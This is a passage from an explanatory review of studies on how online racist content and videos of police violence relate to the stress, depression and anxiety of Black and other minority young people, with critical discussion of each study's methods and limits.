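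This is good evidence that such images cause stress, at least for a few minutes. It is weaker evidence that they affect Black viewers more, because the researchers recruited the two groups differently. Most Black participants answered flyers and received $50, while most White participants took part for course credit. The speech also added stress that someone scrolling through a feed would not feel. But a video with sound could be more disturbing than a photo. Nobody left the study early or reported an adverse reaction, and the researchers did not test whether the stress lasted beyond the session.

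Gallegos and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Sosoo and colleagues, in which Black students felt worse after seeing police violence than after seeing Black people in other kinds of hardship. The students' physical reactions to police violence were stronger than their reactions to neutral images, but not stronger than their reactions to the other hardship. Whether an experiment finds a physical effect can therefore depend on which images it uses for comparison.

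### Mental health after police killings

Researchers cannot randomly assign police killings, but they can compare people interviewed before and after one. Bor and colleagues (2018), in *Police killings and their spillover effects on the mental health*, used answers from 103,710 Black Americans to a national health survey. The survey asked on how many of the past 30 days their mental health had been "not good". The researchers compared changes in states where police had recently killed an unarmed Black person with changes elsewhere:

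effect = (change in states with a killing) − (change in states without one)

In an invented example, the average rises from 4.0 to 4.3 days in states with a killing and from 4.0 to 4.1 in the others. The estimated effect is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 days. Subtracting the change in the other states removes the effect of anything that affected the whole country, such as a recession.

Bor and colleagues found that Black adults reported 0.14 more days of poor mental health a month for each police killing of an unarmed Black person in their state in the previous three months (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.22). That is about one extra day a month for every seven Black adults in the state. The study found no such effect among white respondents, or from killings of armed Black people or unarmed white people.

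Nix and Lozada (2021), in *Police killings of unarmed Black Americans*, checked the original study's data and found 91 cases in which the victim had been armed or the killer was not a police officer acting in the line of duty. When they corrected these cases, every estimate shrank and the effect was no longer statistically significant. The effect may still exist, but the original study is no longer good evidence for it. The original research is also the source of an estimate, cited in the Center for Health Journalism's *The Health Divide*, that such killings could contribute to 55 million extra days of poor mental health a year among Black Americans.

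Curtis, Washburn and colleagues (2021), in *Highly public anti-Black violence is associated with poor mental health days*, come closer to measuring the effect of publicity. They listed 49 widely reported incidents from 2012 to 2017, including police killings, hate-crime murders and decisions not to charge or convict officers, and used Google search volume to measure national interest in each. In weeks with two or more incidents, Black adults reported 0.26 more poor mental health days than in weeks with none. White adults reported no increase, which makes an unrelated national event a less likely cause.

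The number of poor days also rose by 0.13 for every tenfold increase in search interest. Search interest varied more than 100-fold between incidents, so the most searched-for ones would have been followed by about 0.26 more poor days than the least searched-for. This is consistent with media coverage spreading the harm, though people also search for incidents they have heard about from friends or on television.

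The survey asks about the past 30 days, most of which came before the incident that week, so some of the increase may reflect people remembering the whole month as worse because they felt bad on the day of the interview. Curtis and colleagues also found that Google searches for terms related to distress mostly did not rise after the incidents, which is another reason for caution.

Other studies point in the same direction:

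- After police killed an unarmed Black person, emergency visits for depression by Black residents rose 11% over that month and the next three, according to a study of 75 counties that the Center for Health Journalism describes. Hospital records avoid the problem of memory.
- Nearly 30% of Black respondents would have screened positive for depression in the week after George Floyd's murder in May 2020, up 3.2 percentage points from the weeks before, according to Penn Engineering's *Using Big Data to Measure Emotional Well Being*.
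- Black adults also had more sleep problems after news of such killings, as Horvath (2024) reports in an article for Penn Medicine.

All these studies measure the effect of an event and everything that followed it, including news coverage, protests, conversations and fear of the local police. None of them recorded who had watched a video. Far fewer people would have known about Floyd's murder if nobody had filmed it, but many of the people it distressed may have read about it without seeing the footage.

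### Daily diaries of Black teenagers

The diary study *Adolescents’ Daily Race-Related Online Experiences and Mental Health Outcomes* (Tynes, McGee and English, 2025) surveyed 141 Black American adolescents, aged about 15 on average, every day for a week in December 2020. The participants came from a panel built by random selection. Each day they reported what they had encountered online in the past 24 hours and how anxious or depressed they had felt. On average they completed six of the seven surveys.

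Tynes and colleagues then tested whether a teenager felt worse on the day after seeing more racism than usual. In simplified form, their model is:

symptoms today = usual level + (a × symptoms yesterday) + (γ × exposure yesterday) + other factors

A positive γ (gamma) means that more exposure on one day was associated with worse symptoms the next day. The table gives γ for each kind of experience, with its margin of error in brackets.

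| What they met online | Average per day | γ for next-day anxiety | γ for next-day depressive symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial discrimination | 1.4 | 0.19 (0.01 to 0.38) | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.48) |
| Traumatic events, such as police killings | 1.5 | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.11) | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15) |
| Biased algorithms and filters | 0.3 | 0.16 (0.01 to 0.29) | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Positive messages about race | 2.8 | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.13) | 0.06 (−0.002 to 0.14) |

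Anxiety and depressive symptoms were worse the day after each of the three negative experiences. The published models test only next-day symptoms, so they do not show whether the teenagers already felt worse on the day of the experience.

The measure of traumatic events is the closest to violent videos, since one of its two questions asked whether the teenager had seen a viral video of a police officer killing a Black person. The sample questions for "biased algorithms" concern photo filters that make a face look more European and searches that return biased results, not recommended videos. The teenagers' answers would probably not reveal whether feeds showed Black teenagers more violence, because the teenagers had no way to compare their feeds with other people's.

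A diary study compares each teenager's days with their other days, so a difficult home or long-standing depression cannot explain the results. The model also allows for the possibility that feeling low one day leads someone to see or notice more racism the next. But something else that happened on the first day could explain why a teenager felt bad on the second. For example, a teenager who argued with a racist classmate might have received insults online that evening and still felt bad the next day because of the argument.

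The estimate for positive messages and anxiety, 0.06, is the same as the one for traumatic events, but it is less certain and therefore not statistically significant. Tynes and colleagues conclude that only the racist experiences were linked to worse mental health. However, the study is too small to show that watching a police killing affected the next day's anxiety more than reading something encouraging about Black history did.

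*Online Racism and Mental Health Among Black American Adolescents in 2020* (Del Toro and Wang, 2023), a larger diary study, collected 18,454 daily reports from 602 Black and White teenagers over 58 days. In this study, online racial discrimination did predict worse mental health on the same day, and also on the next, for Black teenagers but not for White ones. According to Psychiatric News' *In 2020, Black Youth Experienced More Racial Discrimination Online*, the researchers measured discrimination with one question, which asked whether anyone had said or posted mean or rude things about the teenager because of race. Only 44% of participants took part in the March round and 57% in the October round.

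That question covers personal insults, which mostly arrive through comments and messages. Together, the two diary studies are good evidence that online racism is followed by a worse day. The evidence is stronger for direct insults than for videos of violence against strangers.

### Changes in exposure and depression over a year

A worse day does not necessarily lead to lasting depression. *Identifying online racism* (Gibson, Knox and colleagues, 2026) looked for longer effects in 135 Black adolescents, who answered surveys in autumn 2020 and again a year later. It tested whether an increase in exposure between the surveys was associated with more depression in the second, after adjusting for depression in the first.

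| Change in exposure over the year | Correlation with later depression | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|
| Racism aimed at the teenager | 0.19 | Significant (p = 0.006) |
| Racism aimed at others | 0.19 | Significant (p = 0.009) |
| Footage of violence or arrests | 0.06 | Not significant (p = 0.254) |

These are weak links. A correlation of 0.19 means that changes in exposure account for about 4% of the differences in depression between teenagers.

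Gibson and colleagues suggest that public discussion of police violence may protect viewers, because people who see such a video also see others condemn it. That is possible, but the study does not show that violent footage is less harmful than racist jokes. With 135 people and a measured correlation of 0.06, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.11 to 0.23, which includes 0.19.

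Adjusting for earlier depression rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the teenagers whose exposure rose were already more depressed. It does not show whether the rise in exposure or the later depression came first, because the second survey was used to measure both. A teenager who became depressed in the spring might then have started to see or notice more racism. About three quarters of the 547 Black teenagers in the first survey did not complete the second. Their first-survey answers were similar to those of the teenagers who stayed, but the two groups may have had different experiences afterwards.

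Gibson's group and Tynes's group drew their participants from the same national project, but their exposure figures are hard to reconcile. The average answer for violent footage in the yearly survey was close to "a few times a year", while teenagers in the diary study reported seeing traumatic events an average of 1.5 times a day. A few heavy viewers could have greatly raised the diary average, and people forget most of what they see over a year. Some teenagers may also have counted a well-known video each time it came up in conversation or in a headline. If the yearly survey measures exposure poorly, it could miss a real effect of violent footage on depression.

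### TikTok use and depression among young Black adults

Only one of these mental health studies gives separate results for TikTok. In *Social media use, online racism, and mental health among Black Emerging Adults*, Badejoh, Garrett and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,005 Black Americans aged 18 to 29 in the summer of 2024. They asked about symptoms of depression and anxiety, and how often respondents used each of six platforms and encountered racism online.

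People who used TikTok more also reported more online racism, even after the researchers adjusted for use of the other five platforms. The same was true of Reddit and X, but not of YouTube, Facebook or Instagram. Each extra point on a five-point scale of reported exposure to online racism was associated with about twice the odds of scoring above the usual cut-off for depression.

Combining the two links gives an indirect effect. For each step up in TikTok use, for example from "a few times a day" to "many times a day", the odds of depression were about 6% higher by way of racism. But the overall link between TikTok use and depression was close to zero:

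| Link between one more step of TikTok use and depression | Change in odds |
|---|---|
| Through online racism | about 6% higher |
| Overall | about 3% higher (from 8% lower to 15% higher) |

Badejoh and colleagues treat this as support for "full mediation", meaning that racism accounts for the whole link between TikTok and depression, but there was no clear overall link to account for. TikTok may do some harm through racism and some good in other ways, such as humour or contact with friends, or it may have no effect.

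A single survey cannot separate these possibilities. Depressed people may remember more racism. The racism scale also covers everything people saw online, so some of the racism TikTok users reported may have appeared on other sites. The sample came from commercial panels, and half of its members scored above the cut-off for depression. The study measured overall TikTok use, not what appeared in the For You feed.

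Such links do not establish causation, as the Instagram result shows. After the researchers adjusted for exposure to racism, each extra step of Instagram use was associated with 19% lower odds of depression. Instagram could be protecting its users, or people could be using it less when they become depressed.

### What minority young people in Britain say

*Youth, Race and Social Media* (Woodger, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest British study in this literature to ask young people how they think online content has affected them. Researchers at Goldsmiths, University of London, surveyed 809 people aged 16 to 24 from ethnic minorities in 2022 and 2023, and spoke to another 110 in focus groups and interviews.

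About 95% of those surveyed had seen violent or abusive content about race on social media. Of all respondents, 16% saw it every day, another 38% at least once a week and 41% occasionally. The first two figures add up to 54%, but the report's weekly total is 56%. The most common form was racist comments on other people's posts (73%), followed by videos or images of racial violence (62%), and 30% had received racist private messages.

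The survey then asked how racial content on social media had affected respondents' lives.

| Part of life | Negative effect | Positive effect | Both, in balance | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe | 58% | 4% | 24% | 14% |
| Relationships with authority | 52% | 4% | 24% | 20% |
| Mental wellbeing | 42% | 7% | 40% | 11% |
| Friendships within their racial group | 4% | 57% | 19% | 20% |

These answers cover more than violent videos, because "racial content" in the survey also included activism, fashion and news about racism in sport. Respondents were also judging for themselves what had affected them, and they could be mistaken. The same is true of the teenagers who told the Youth Endowment Fund that seeing weapons online made them feel less safe.

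Few of the young people who reported racist content to a platform were satisfied with the response. Of all those surveyed, 85% had reported such content, 39% had received no answer, 40% had received an unsatisfactory one, and 6% were satisfied. Among those who complained, nearly half received no reply and about one in 14 were satisfied. These figures do not show how many of the reported posts broke the platforms' rules.

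None of these percentages is a reliable estimate for all minority young people in Britain. The researchers found most respondents through paid posts on Instagram, and people who have experienced racism online are more likely to stop for an advertisement about it. About 97% of the respondents used Instagram, 68% were female and 94% lived in England. Advertisements aimed at young men only partly corrected the gender imbalance, and those aimed at other parts of the UK hardly changed the regional one. Recruitment ended when Instagram stopped approving the posts. The researchers suspect that other users had reported the posts as discriminatory because they invited only minorities.

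Meta paid for the study through what the researchers call an independent grant. The findings are unflattering to the company, so there is little reason to think the funding made them milder.

The focus groups are more useful for suggesting how harm might arise. Participants linked their distrust of police and teachers to widely shared cases, such as George Floyd's murder and the strip search of a Black schoolgirl in London known as Child Q. Some felt overwhelmed and took breaks from social media, while others felt they had become numb. Many believed that replying to a racist post brought more such posts into their feeds, which is plausible given how test accounts' feeds respond to engagement.

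The evidence of harm to LGBTQ+ young people in these studies is much weaker. Stewart (2025), in *Social Media Is Filling the Gaps in Black Mental Health*, describes a survey of more than 1,600 Black Americans aged 18 to 25 by the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, where Stewart is a research fellow. Gender-diverse respondents reported significantly more distress and anxiety than others, but prejudice at home, at school or at work could produce this difference without any contribution from a feed. Ofcom found that LGBTQ+ adults in Britain recall more homophobic and transphobic content than other adults, but this does not show that the content harmed them.

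### False information and what people do about it

False videos can do harm without upsetting anyone, so studies of stress and depression would miss most of it. A person has to see a claim, believe it and act on it:

share harmed = share who see it × share of those who come to believe it × share of those who act on it

Suppose a false video about a vaccine reaches 30% of Spanish-speaking adults in a city. It persuades 10% of those viewers, and 20% of those persuaded skip the vaccine as a result. The share harmed is 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.6%. That is one-fiftieth of the share who saw the video, but in a city with 100,000 Spanish-speaking adults it is 600 people. A survey that measured only how many adults had seen the video would give the same result, 30%, if nobody had changed their mind.

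The foundation's survey measured slightly more than exposure. Stewart reports that nearly three in four respondents had unintentionally shared false content on social media. Respondents could report this only if they had later learned the content was false, so the figure leaves out anyone who still believed what they had shared. The question covered all subjects and platforms, and the survey had no white comparison group.

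Stewart is most concerned about mental health. Nearly half of the respondents turned to platforms such as YouTube, X and TikTok for advice about it. Many popular posts there reduce a diagnosis to a personality trait, for example by suggesting that people who overthink probably have anxiety. Someone who believes this might wrongly decide they are ill, or might see a doctor about a real problem they had ignored. The survey did not measure either outcome.

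The harm also depends on what people would have done without the videos. According to Stewart, 46% of Black adults have difficulty finding a provider who understands their background, and 34% have concerns about cost. Someone with no access to a therapist may get no advice at all without an imperfect video. But the same feed harms people who put off treatment because a video promises a quick cure.

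To test for effects on health or voting, researchers would have to change what people see, or at least measure their beliefs before and after they watch. People who already distrust vaccines are more likely to watch anti-vaccine videos, so a link between viewing and refusing a vaccine could run in either direction. The experiment that removed most untrustworthy sources from Facebook and Instagram feeds avoided this problem and found no measurable change in attitudes on average. The effect could differ for Black and Hispanic adults, who in KFF's poll were more likely than others to trust health information on TikTok.

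A false video can also harm people who never see it, for example by persuading employers or voters that most migrants are criminals. Surveys of minority viewers can't detect this harm, so researchers would have to study how the video changes the way other people treat minorities.

### Support, community and footage that documents abuse

These apps also provide things that minority users value. The Black teenagers in Tynes and colleagues' diary study reported almost as many positive messages about race as racist experiences. In the Goldsmiths survey, 89% had seen positive activism, and 57% said racial content had improved their friendships with people of their own background. Woodger and colleagues found this mattered most to young people in places with few other minorities. Many respondents to the foundation's survey used social media to find news centred on Black voices and to express themselves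 freely.

These benefits are no better established than the harms. Most of the evidence is again self-reported, and the diary study showed no improvement in mood the day after positive messages.

Involvement in a movement may change how violent footage affects people. *Support for Black Lives Matter may buffer against the psychological toll* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a survey of 167 Black young adults that AuBuchon and colleagues conducted between November 2020 and January 2021. Participants who had seen more videos and news of police violence were more anxious, except those who strongly supported Black Lives Matter. The researchers think the movement gives people solidarity and a sense of purpose. It is also possible that people who were coping well had more energy for activism. With so few participants, the difference between supporters and others could easily change in a larger study.

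Violent footage can also serve as evidence. Videos showed a Minneapolis police officer kneeling on George Floyd's neck for 9 minutes and 29 seconds while Floyd said he couldn't breathe. According to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, public revulsion at these videos gave new momentum to Black Lives Matter, and the murder set off protests around the world. A count of violent content would include every copy of this footage, and a rule against all videos of killings would remove it.

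Such footage can lower trust in the police, and people disagree about whether that is a harm. *Police violence reduces trust in the police among Black residents* examined attitudes around the time of the 2020 police shooting of Jacob Blake, a Black man. Trust fell substantially only among Black respondents, and most of the effects were short-lived. The paper cites an earlier study that instead found larger changes among white Americans after George Floyd's murder. A person who trusts the police less may hesitate to call them in an emergency. But if the police do treat Black residents worse, lower trust is more accurate, and the conduct in the video causes the harm.

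Some young people in the Goldsmiths study said that social media had helped them understand how widespread racism is, but many felt overwhelmed by brutal videos, even when people shared them with good intentions. They wanted more control over what appeared in their feeds. A platform could hide the footage behind a warning so that people choose whether to watch. That would probably spare viewers some distress, but not all of it, since participants in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment showed signs of stress after seeing only photos and a few lines of text.
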